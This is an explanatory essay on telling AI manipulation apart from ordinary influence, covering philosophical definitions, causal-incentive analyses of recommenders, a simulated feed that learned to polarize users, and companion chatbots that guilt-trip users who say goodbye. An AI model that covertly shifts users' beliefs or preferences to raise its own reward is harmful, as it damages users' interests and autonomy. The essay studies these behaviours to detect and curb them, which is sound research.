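# Telling manipulation apart from ordinary influence when every AI output affects the user

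## Why ordinary influence is hard to tell from manipulation

Manipulation is getting people to think, feel or act differently, usually by means other than honest argument or force. Flattery, guilt trips and misleading sales talk are everyday examples. Philosophers began publishing papers on what the word means only in the 1970s (Cohen, *An Elusive Concept*, 2025). Computer scientists and regulators now ask what counts as manipulation by artificial intelligence, mainly by chatbots and recommender systems (software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees). Developers train many of these systems on signals such as clicks, watch time or users' approval, and a system can sometimes raise those signals by changing the user instead of serving the user better, even if nobody at the company intended it.

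Manipulation is hard to tell from ordinary influence because useful systems also change people routinely. A forecast, search engine or tutor would be pointless if it never changed anyone's beliefs or plans. A change in the user is therefore not enough to show manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are economically and socially valuable because they do. People may even ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

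Influence here means any change in a person's beliefs, preferences, feelings or behaviour that a system's output causes. If "manipulation" is defined as broadly, the word no longer separates the cases worth preventing from ordinary influence. *CCC/Code 8.7* (2021), a workshop report on using AI against modern slavery, says that nearly all conversational interactions with AI can be seen as a form of manipulation, and that even the order of search results is an attempt to influence behaviour. It therefore adds a second word, "undesirable", for the cases worth preventing, and explains that word by danger to the user or by benefit to the provider at the user's expense.

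### Too wide and too narrow

A definition of manipulation over-generates when it counts plainly ordinary influence as manipulation, and under-generates when it misses what is plainly manipulation. Philosophers tend to call such definitions "over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive". Changing a definition to fix one of these faults often introduces the other.

The popular idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason covers too much or too little, depending on what "bypasses" means. Cohen calls it "hugely overinclusive", because a smile at a clerk or a smart suit at a job interview also works on people without going through their reasoning, and normally nobody would call either one manipulation. A stricter reading limits "bypassing" to what people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March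 2026) lists ten tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgement. None of them shuts out the target's deliberation completely, so none would be manipulation on the strict reading.

Comparing nearly identical cases is a good way to find such faults. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a father who spends a whole weekend telling his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. In the second case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends a whole weekend telling her that this was wrong, and she feels guilty and pays it back. Barnhill considers only the first case manipulation, though in both the father repeats himself and Janice acts from guilt. The difference seems to be that guilt is appropriate for embezzling money but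 not for taking a trip, and measuring how guilty Janice feels would not reveal that.

### Describing manipulation without condemning it

Few philosophers like defining manipulation as wrongful influence, though doing so could settle how it differs from ordinary influence. Such a "moralized" definition makes wrongness part of what manipulation is, much as "wrongful homicide" defines murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Allen Wood's objection that moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn it. If manipulation is wrong by definition, calling something manipulation no longer gives a reason to condemn it. There also seem to be cases of justified manipulation, such as an interrogator playing on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where a bomb is hidden.

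A descriptive definition of manipulation avoids words such as wrongful, harmful or illegitimate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes this approach, classifying the ways of influencing people, including manipulation, before addressing when each is permissible. Such a definition is also practical for AI, because an auditor can search a system's outputs for false statements but not for wrongness until somebody has told her what is wrong. A descriptive definition may still explain why manipulation has a bad reputation, by tying it to something people have separate reasons to dislike, such as deception.

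### Whether manipulation must do harm

A harm condition is a clause under which influence is manipulation only if it damages the person. Read narrowly, this means damage to the person's interests, such as health, money or peace of mind. A wider reading also includes damage to autonomy, roughly the capacity to reflect and decide for oneself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* distinguishes the two kinds of damage and notes that an encounter can leave someone materially better off but with less autonomy.

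El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw much the same distinction between outcome harm and process harm. Outcome harm results from having been persuaded, while process harm lies in the persuasion itself, when it exploits a person's biases or bypasses their judgement. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which is influence by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. On their account, rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Since both manipulation and rational persuasion can have bad outcomes, a bad outcome cannot be what distinguishes them.

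Researchers have other reasons for wanting a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on harm to interests. People disagree about which changes are harmful, such as whether a news feed hurts its readers by moving them to the political left or right. Carroll and colleagues expect any attempt to identify harmful shifts in realistic settings to be politically fraught. Harm is also hard to measure. One formal account they discuss holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this account requires a baseline for how her beliefs or preferences would have developed under some comparison system or none, which nobody can observe. Harm also varies from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that persuading people to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

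Influence is even harder to judge when its effects build up slowly. A chatbot can shift someone over many conversations in steps too small to notice, and no recommender can addict anyone with a single video. By the time harm is visible, the influence has already happened and other possible causes have accumulated. An evaluator who examines the process can at least do so during the conversation.

Some manipulation seems to do its target good, which is the oldest and probably the strongest reason it is hard to tell from ordinary influence. Barnhill imagines a stubborn heart patient who refuses his medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. He smiles and takes it. This lowers his risk of another heart attack, but Barnhill still calls the nurse's flirting manipulation. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems that steer people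 towards healthier habits or better learning, which may use manipulative means for good ends.

Still, there are good reasons to keep harm in the definition. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that plenty of manipulation is legal, such as getting children to eat vegetables by promising a reward, and that a legal wrong requires proof of some harm beyond a merely social one. The EU's ban on manipulative AI has such a condition. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early paper on how chatbots might go wrong, concedes that its definition of manipulation may be too broad because it includes influence that is not to the person's detriment, such as images of the dangers of smoking. A harm condition would exclude those images, but the paper accepts the broader definition because it aims to notice such influence when it occurs and mitigate it where appropriate. Even Barnhill, after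 rejecting several rival definitions, settles on one that mentions self-interest. On this definition, the manipulator makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are *typically* not in that person's interest, or are unlikely to be in the case at hand. The word "typically" allows for exceptions such as the nurse.

Requiring harm in a definition of manipulation may add nothing if harm includes harm to autonomy. El-Sayed and colleagues treat damage to autonomy or to the integrity of a person's thinking as part of every manipulative process, and if they are right, requiring such damage excludes no further cases. Otherwise, the requirement depends on first settling a philosophical dispute about when manipulation damages autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that later widens her choices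 and sharpens her self-reflection, and it reports Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation usually leaves its victim's power of choice in place.

Papers from 2026 define manipulation differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, with no mention of harm. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, counts influence as manipulation only if it primarily serves the system's or the designer's objectives and not the user's reflective interests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, on the grounds that getting around someone's capacity to reason is generally considered harmful in itself.

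### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues describe a four-axis space of possible definitions of manipulation rather than a single definition. Anyone defining manipulation has to decide which axes to include and how strictly to apply them.

The first is incentives. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training, so it has an incentive to influence users if changing them can earn it more reward. This incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It is not strictly necessary either. An untrained system producing random outputs has a tiny chance of producing a manipulative one, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

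Requiring intent is meant to separate accidental effects from a pattern of behaviour. On one definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. A proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner comes down to three tests: the agent performed the action, it could have done something else, and by its own model of the world no alternative had a higher expected payoff. The third test is hard to apply to a language model because an outsider cannot simply read its picture of the world from its internal workings. Without the intent requirement, though, a system that stumbled into covert and harmful behaviour once, while trying out actions at random, would count as a manipulator.

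Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Guilt trips are a difficulty for this view, because their targets often know what is happening.

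The last axis is harm, which has the problems already described, but leaving it out creates another. Some researchers have proposed classifying all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it harms anyone. Under that rule, many teaching programs would count as manipulative because they are designed to influence students.

### Six test cases

Six cases can serve as a fixed test for any proposed definition. Three of them are ordinary influence, and a good definition should exclude them:

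- A weather assistant forecasts rain and the user takes an umbrella. This example is invented, and deliberately dull: a belief changes and an action follows.
- A maths tutor chooses exercises so as to change what a pupil believes. Carroll and colleagues use nearly this case. A system that learns by trial and reward how to order exercises has an incentive to alter students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not act on it.
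- A graphic warning shows what smoking does to the body. The example runs through the literature; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds such images not obviously manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new.

The other three are manipulation, or so most people would say, and a good definition should include them:

- A video feed narrows a viewer's tastes until the viewer is easy to predict. Carroll and colleagues note that recommenders could have an incentive to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.
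- A companion chatbot makes the user feel guilty for leaving. This one comes from the market. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells the app replied with one of six manipulative tactics, among them appeals to guilt such as "You're leaving already?"
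- A chatbot with the goal of stopping someone from flying tells them about recent plane crashes, all of them real, and leaves out the flights that landed safely. Carroll and colleagues give the example with a human speaker, to show that manipulation needs no false statement.

Each harmless case closely resembles one of the bad ones. The tutor and the video feed both choose the next item to change someone's mind, and both earn reward for doing so. The smoking warning and the companion both influence people through their feelings. The forecast and the talk of crashes both consist of true statements about a risk. A definition based only on reward, only on emotion, or only on truth will therefore classify both cases in a pair the same way.

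Harm to the user's interests is a limited test for manipulation, because cases that look manipulative may do little or no harm. The viewer with narrowed tastes may enjoy the videos more than before. The companion's user may lose only ten minutes. The person who stays at home may have a lovely weekend and never regret missing the flight. One could argue that each of them has still lost something, but that argument relies on autonomy or on how the system influenced them.

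In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They call the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. They add that measures against manipulation will probably curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications of AI.

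## Counting every incentive to change the user

The broadest proposals treat a system as manipulative, or at least as suspect, whenever it can gain by changing its user. They are attractive because they don't require anyone to examine the user's mind or decide which changes are bad. Anyone who knows what a system can affect and what earns it reward can work out its incentives on paper.

Most of this work concerns recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually forms a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Such a recommender can optimize for clicks that come dozens of recommendations later. Showing someone an article she dislikes now may therefore increase the recommender's total reward, if it makes her easier to please afterwards.

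### Paths from decision to reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses causal influence diagrams, a technique taken from Tom Everitt and colleagues, to look for this possibility. A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows a system's decisions as squares, variables in the world as circles and the system's rewards as diamonds, with arrows for causal effects. A dashed arrow into a square marks information the system has when it makes that decision.

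For example, a news feed might recommend three articles in a row. The state is the recommender's record of the user's recent clicks, which starts as S1. The recommender chooses an article, A1. After the user clicks or doesn't, the record becomes S2 and the recommender receives a reward, R1. The next two steps work the same way.

Clicks alone are a poor guide to a user's interests, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable at each step for the user's actual interests, labelled U1, U2 and U3 (Kasirzadeh and Evans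 use θ). The user's interests affect the next click, and each article can affect the user's later interests.

Two kinds of path now lead from the first article to a reward:

- A1 → S2 → R1. The article suits the user, who clicks on it.
- A1 → U2 → S3 → R2. The article changes the user's interests, and her changed interests make her likelier to click on the second article.

Under the graphical test, a system has an instrumental control incentive on every variable that lies on a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The path through U2 gives the feed such an incentive to influence its user. A longer feed only adds longer paths of the same kind.

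The path does not show that any particular change in the user would raise the recommender's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say the recommender has an "instrumental goal" only if it can cause some change in the user and that change would raise its expected reward. In the first of their two definitions, user tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at any step. Tampering can be learnable even if the recommender never discovers the opportunity.

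A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs from the one it would have learned had its recommendations not affected the user's later preferences. More exactly, let π be the policy it learned and π′ the policy the same learning process would have produced without the arrow from each article to the user's next interests. The recommender exploits user tampering if π(s) and π′(s) differ in at least one state s.

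### A feed that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news feed to see whether a standard algorithm would exploit such an opportunity. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned one point per click.

The five users were defined mainly by their click probabilities. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for each of the other sources. The "moderate left" user began at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and a centrist clicked on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%. The centrist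 was not affected in this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on a simplified version of research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

A feed could get more clicks by polarizing a user. If it showed the strong left user only left-wing articles, it would get 12 clicks on average from 30 recommendations. Suppose it showed her eight right-wing articles first, and these were enough to raise her click rate on left-wing articles to its ceiling. On average, it would then get about one click from those eight and 16 or 17 from the 22 left-wing articles after them.

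The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Commercial systems more often use a version with deep neural networks, but that version might have settled on a harmless policy by accident. The simple version provably converges on the highest-reward policy. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session using left-wing and centrist articles to identify their tastes. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist articles that matched their existing tastes. It used the same strategy on new users with different click probabilities, and repeated training runs produced the same strategy.

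Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with two others. One recommended at random throughout, and the other did so for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had received the most clicks per article. The second policy performed about as well as the learned one, so polarizing people was not the only way to do well. They find this more worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on the polarizing policy anyway.

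Neither comparison policy is π′, the policy from a world where articles cannot change anyone, so the evidence for exploitation is the strategy itself. It is good evidence, because a recommender that could not change a left-wing user would have little reason to spend a quarter of the session on articles she ignores. The simulation shows much less about real feeds, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their users. Their algorithm found that weakness, but the simulation doesn't show whether real readers have one that a feed could exploit as easily.

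### Incentives that stay hidden

An incentive can exist for years without affecting what a system does, then start to affect it after a small change in training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies recommenders whose performance depends on predicting what users will click. Such a recommender can improve by making better predictions or by making its audience more predictable. For example, it might alter users' interests or drive unpredictable users away.

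They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

One of their experiments is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The experimenters set the program to maximise only its reward in the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary learning algorithms it didn't. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The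 reward had not changed, but selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. A version of Q-learning without selection also ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simplified simulation of a news site. Population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a weak system might pass an inspection that its stronger successor would fail. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the later effects of its own actions, largely removed the problem in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well on the news site. Carroll and colleagues worry that companies may create the same pressure without reinforcement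 learning, by repeatedly retraining and adjusting their recommenders and keeping whatever is most profitable.

The graphical test would give the same result for a learner that ignores an incentive and one that pursues it, since both face the same decisions and rewards. The test shows that the incentive exists, and the training method helps determine whether the learner pursues it.

Carroll and colleagues list this paper, along with an earlier version of the work on user tampering, among proposals to classify all intentional influence as manipulative. That description is odd, because David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and Carroll and colleagues' paper, and the 2020 paper repeatedly states that the shifts it describes are not inherently bad. Its example of a good shift is a collision alarm that warns drivers in time to prevent the crashes it predicts. A footnote adds that designers should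 not want to prevent people's preferences from changing through good arguments or evidence. Krueger and colleagues consider a shift undesirable when it conflicts with what the designers meant the system to do. That standard is sensible, but nobody could apply it by looking at incentives alone.

### Scoring every change

Some researchers measure changes in the user directly. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Mirror, a benchmark that compares recommenders on simulated users. Each user first sees every item on its own, and the chance of a click serves as the user's initial preference for that item. The items the user is most likely to click are their favourites. The recommender then trains and interacts with the same users, and the benchmark compares the results with their initial preferences.

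Its manipulation score rises when a list of recommendations attracts more clicks than a list in order of initial preference, and when a smaller share of those clicks goes to favourites. Writing C for the click rate and F for the favourites' share of clicks, with D for the list under test and U for the list in order of preference, the score is

exp( max[(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0] + max[(C_D − C_U)/(C_U + C_D), 0] ).

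The lowest possible score is 1. A second measure, preference shift, compares the user's ranking of favourites before and after a series of recommendations. It runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

The benchmark detects cases that look like manipulation. In one example, a traveller's favourite option is fast but expensive. A slow, cheap option becomes more tempting if the list also includes a decoy that is even slower and costs more than it does. When the list put the slow, cheap option and its decoy at the top, the average click rate rose only from 25.6% to 26.4%, but the favourite's share of clicks fell from 50% to 24%.

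Other results are harder to interpret. In a simulation with topics of varying quality, one recommender planned ahead and steered users towards better topics, which kept them on the platform for longer. Users' favourite topics received 28% of its clicks, against 67% for a recommender that followed initial preferences, and the planning recommender shifted preferences more than eight times as much. It therefore looked far more manipulative, but these figures would be the same whether it had educated people's taste or got them hooked.

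In another test, Zhu and colleagues used a model of users trained on records from an online game company. A recommender that only followed users' initial preferences still produced a preference shift of 0.65, while one trained to maximize clicks produced 0.77. Most of the shift under the click-maximizing recommender would therefore have happened under the first one too, even though the first did the least to cause change. Zhu and colleagues subtract the first recommender's score when they plot the others, so in practice they already measure change against a baseline.

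Carroll and colleagues criticize the benchmark for equating manipulation with "any significant change in preference". That describes the preference shift measure well enough. Zhu and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, as exploiting people's psychological weaknesses and biases to get better results, but their measure of change cannot show whether a weakness was involved.

A measure of change can also miss manipulation that keeps people as they are. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, suggests that changing people's preferences could plausibly count as manipulation, but its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is of how difficult a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. A video feed that has already narrowed a viewer's tastes could keep them narrow indefinitely with almost no further change.

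### The trouble with the maths tutor

The graphical test flags the video feed, the companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving and the chatbot that talks someone out of flying, provided that each earned its reward by changing the user. It also flags the maths tutor that learns which exercise to set next. The tutor earns reward when the pupil's later answers improve, and the path to those answers runs through the pupil's beliefs. This is Carroll and colleagues' main objection to the broad proposals. If every such incentive counts, teaching is manipulation, and so is much of what makes other systems useful. The test also gives the same result whether or not pupils agreed to be taught.

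Another problem is that the same output can pass or fail the test depending on how it was chosen. If the weather assistant is trained by comparing its forecasts with the weather, its reward doesn't depend on how a forecast affects the user. If it is trained on users' ratings, the reward does depend on this, because a forecast that makes a user take an umbrella keeps her dry, and she then gives a good rating. The wording of the forecast could be the same in both cases. Similarly, the smoking warning on a cigarette packet involves no learning system or reward, but software that chose the same picture because it made people quit would fail the test.

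One fix is to forbid incentives to change some parts of the user and allow incentives to change others. The tutor could then change what pupils know about fractions but not how they vote. The arrows do not show which changes are welcome, so somebody has to decide, and the test was attractive because it seemed to avoid that decision. Kasirzadeh and Evans already make such a distinction, since they regard influence on the record of clicks as desirable and influence on the user's interests as undesirable. But their undesirable category is very broad. They use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a news site that won clicks by making its readers better informed would have the same forbidden incentive as one that polarized them.

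The second definition of user tampering is better because it excludes influence that a system has not learned to use. A weather assistant trained for accuracy would learn to make the same forecasts even if they had no effect on users. Its influence on the user is a side effect, so under this definition it does not count as tampering.

The maths tutor still fails because its policy depends on exercises changing pupils. If exercises could not change them, it would have no reason to teach fractions before ratios, and if it were rewarded for correct answers, it would set whatever the pupil could already do. The definition mentions preferences, while a tutor changes beliefs, but Kasirzadeh and Evans do not separate the two. Even if they did, a recommender would still fail if its user had asked it to get her interested in mathematics.

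The definition can even apply to a system that only adapts to changes in its users. For example, a music service that optimizes only for the next click happens to play someone a jazz record, and she starts to like jazz. In the actual world, the service can learn that people who have just heard jazz are more likely to want more, so it plays her another jazz record. In the counterfactual world, where hearing jazz changes nobody's taste, it would play something else. The two policies differ, even though the service never played anything in order to change her. Taken literally, the definition also applies if the policies differ in just one state, and two training runs of the same algorithm may differ that much by chance.

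The definition can also miss clear cases of manipulation by chatbots. A companion chatbot that learned to guilt-trip users by imitating human writing might do so in both worlds, because no reward for changing users ever shaped that behavior. The definition was written for media recommenders, and in 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied causal influence diagrams to language models.

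The counterfactual comparison isolates an important kind of influence, the kind a system has learned to use for its own reward, which is close to intentional influence. But intent alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence, because a good teacher intends to change people as much as a swindler does.

### Precaution and power

A broad test may still be worth having as a precaution. Krueger and colleagues point out that managing incentives lets designers discourage a whole class of strategies without predicting each one. This matters most for influence that takes months, which an evaluator could easily miss. Kasirzadeh and Evans urge significant caution about using reinforcement learning for media recommendations until someone finds workable protections. Even Carroll and colleagues, who reject the broad definition, do not think society should wait for a better one before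 acting. They recommend making audits easier, tackling the business incentives to build manipulative systems, and helping users understand how the systems work.

The strength of the argument from precaution depends on what happens to a system that fails the test. An audit would be a small burden on the tutor's makers, while a ban would end the tutor. Training that removes the incentive would suit a news feed much better than a teaching program. Precaution therefore supports treating an incentive to influence people as a reason to investigate, but investigators will need another way to recognize manipulation.

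Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think that focusing on individual acts of manipulation misses most of what is wrong. They argue that manipulation involves undermining someone's ability to choose what serves her goals, for example by preying on her emotions or biases, and that it can happen openly. But they doubt that targeted advertising does this to most people with much success, citing research that suggests any one person is unlikely to be swayed, especially when the stakes are high. They also give little weight to the charge that feeds are addictive, since video games are too. Their evidence comes mainly from advertising and may be a poor guide to chatbots that talk with someone for hours.

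Small effects on individuals can add up to large effects on groups, which Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. A message that changes only one vote in 200 would change 50,000 votes among ten million voters. The particular result troubles them less than a few people having the means to do this to so many. Even influence that doesn't work can do damage, because citizens who believe that others are being controlled stop trying to reason with them. Only the companies know how well the influence works.

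Benn and Lazar therefore see the underlying problem as one of legitimacy. Individual users' consent does little to justify this kind of power over a whole society. But the obvious remedies also require somebody to hold a great deal of power, and Benn and Lazar think giving it to national governments would be even worse than leaving it with technology companies.

This view largely avoids the objection about the maths tutor. On this view, the tutor's incentive to change its pupils matters less than who controls the tutor and whether anyone outside the company can find out what it does and object. But a developer choosing between two farewell messages for a companion app still needs to know which is manipulative, and a complaint about the company's power would apply equally to both. Stochastic manipulation needs a similar distinction, because a public health campaign also changes the behaviour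 of a small share of a large population. Whether the campaign manipulates those people depends on how its message changes their minds.

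## Comparison with a random recommender

People's tastes change whether or not the change serves a recommender's objective. Someone who watches cooking videos in January may prefer football by June for reasons that have little to do with her feed. To isolate the feed's effect, one can compare her tastes in June with what they would have been with a different feed, or with none, and treat only the difference as suspect.

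*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of this idea for recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare a recommender's policy with the one it would have learned if users could not change. The 2022 paper instead compares two versions of the user, so an evaluator can use its method without knowing what reward the recommender received.

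A company that chooses a recommender also chooses, knowingly or not, what its users will come to like. The 2022 paper proposes that companies predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before releasing it, check whether those changes look unwanted and, if necessary, train the recommender to avoid them.

### Safe shifts

Checking is difficult because there is no agreed list of good and bad changes in taste. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead identify a few ways a person's preferences might change over time that designers can more or less trust, and call them *safe shifts*. The list need not be complete. If users' preferences stay close to a safe shift, things should not go too badly, but if they end up far from all of them, somebody should take a closer look.

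"Far" needs a measure. The model describes each item with a list of numbers and the user's preferences with another list of the same length. Engagement is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It is high for an item that suits the user and negative for one that goes against her tastes.

Let x_t be the item she picks at step t from the feed of recommender π. Let u_t^π be her preferences by then, and u_t^safe the preferences she would have had at the same step on the safe course. The distance between the two courses is

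D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe ],

where E stands for an average over chance. Both terms concern the same items. The first is how much she engages with what she picked, and the second is how much she would have engaged with it if her tastes had gone the safe way. If a viewer now scores wrestling clips at 0.9 and would otherwise have scored them at 0.2, each clip she picks adds 0.7 to D.

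Unlike an ordinary distance, D can be negative, and it depends only on items the user actually picked. A feed that showed someone only cooking could destroy her love of opera, and D would still be zero as long as she liked cooking only as much as she would have anyway. The 2022 paper says other measures could easily replace this one.

### Why random items

The first safe course in the paper fixes u_t^safe at the user's initial preferences. The paper calls this choice very crude. People change their minds without any help from a recommender, and training a system only to score well on this measure would push it to keep its users' preferences exactly as they were.

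The second is what the paper calls *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, these would be the shifts of a user who knows everything on the platform and fully controls how her preferences develop. She could take in all the content directly, rather than through a small, slanted selection. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the paper instead uses an ordinary user with a feed of random items to approximate having no recommender. A random feed has no strategy, does not react to clicks and does not give the user a skewed idea of what else is available.

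A random recommender is still far from the ideal of an all-knowing user choosing from everything, because it offers the user only a handful of items, most of which probably bore her. A random selection is also only as balanced as the catalogue it draws from. In the paper's simulation, the content covers all possible tastes evenly, but on a real platform, random selection favours whatever people upload most.

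Unlike a simple measure of change, though, the natural baseline can detect a feed that keeps a viewer's tastes narrow. If a random feed would have weakened those tastes, D is positive even though her preferences did not change.

### Users on a circle

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the proposal on simulated users, because evaluating the measure requires knowing people's true preferences. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, so engagement at each step ranged from −1 (the item pointed the opposite way) to 1 (a perfect match). Users' initial tastes clustered around 130°.

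Users' tastes tended to move towards two regions, near 80° and near 270°. Users chose less randomly in the first and much less randomly in the second, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The users also adapted to their feeds, in a way based on an economic theory of chosen preferences. They expected future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their tastes drifted towards what such feeds would satisfy.

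To predict these drifts, the researchers trained a neural network on three quarters of 10,000 simulated ten-step browsing histories and kept the rest for testing. Its input was limited to what a platform would see, which is what the feed offered and what the user picked. The researchers also had to assume how preferences turn into choices, since otherwise many different preferences could explain the same clicks.

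They then compared recommenders that optimized only for the next choice with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon. Each kind had an unpenalized version, which maximized engagement, and a penalized version, which maximized the equally weighted sum of three scores for engagement with the same items, one each under the user's current, initial, and natural preferences.

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, the highest of the four. The same items would have scored −1.09 under natural preferences, so on balance users would have disliked what they ended up choosing. The difference, D, is 8.58. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the natural-preference score rose to 4.57, reducing D to 0.71. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight. It is about 30% relative to the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, but only 8% relative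 to the unpenalized short-sighted one, which scored 5.71.

The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to plan for changes in its users, yet it pushed them in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. Its natural-preference score was 2.01, so D was 3.70. Comparing outcomes reveals this effect, which we would miss if we looked only at incentives or searched for long-term plans.

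All these scores use the simulated users' true preferences. Using the neural network's estimates instead gave the same ranking of recommenders but different scores. For the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, the network estimated a natural-preference score of 2.05 when the true score was −1.09, and an engagement score of 5.58 when the true score was 7.49. The estimated D was therefore about 3.5, less than half the true value. A company that compared such estimates with a fixed threshold for concern could easily miss a large shift.

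The simulation shows that the calculation can work if people are roughly like the simulated users, but not that they are. The researchers set up the environment so that reinforcement learning's incentive to change people would affect the system's behavior, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and may not be stable enough to represent as points on a circle. The training data were unusually convenient, since about half came from a policy that showed the random feed four times out of five. Most real platforms have far more records of ranked feeds than of random ones.

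### An informed reader and a polarizing baseline

Suppose a news feed starts showing clear reports about a war to someone with little interest in foreign affairs, and after a few months she looks for them herself. On a site that carries mainly sport and celebrity news, a random feed would have left her indifferent. Every foreign report she now reads adds to D, so the feed scores worse as it gets better at its job. The same problem arises if the maths tutor is compared with exercises in random order, because good teaching produces different results from random exercises. The criterion therefore counts some ordinary influence as manipulation, though less than a rule against every change would, since it excludes changes that would have happened anyway.

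The comparison can also miss influence that we might object to. In the simulation, the random feed drew users from 130° towards the attractor at 80°, while the unpenalized recommenders drew them towards 270°. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues ask how we would feel about the movement towards 270° if the circle stood for political views. The same question applies to the movement towards 80°. If 80° were an extreme party, a recommender that moved everyone there at the natural pace would have a D of about zero.

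In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues concede that users' natural shifts might themselves be polarizing and that the choice of baseline contains a hidden value judgement. The method treats changes it labels "natural" as needing no justification, although the word sounds merely descriptive.

The framework allows designers to add other shifts to the safe list, such as those of a reader who becomes better informed. The news feed's effect on that reader would then count as safe. But someone would have to define "better informed", which is a more honest way to make the judgement but not an easier one.

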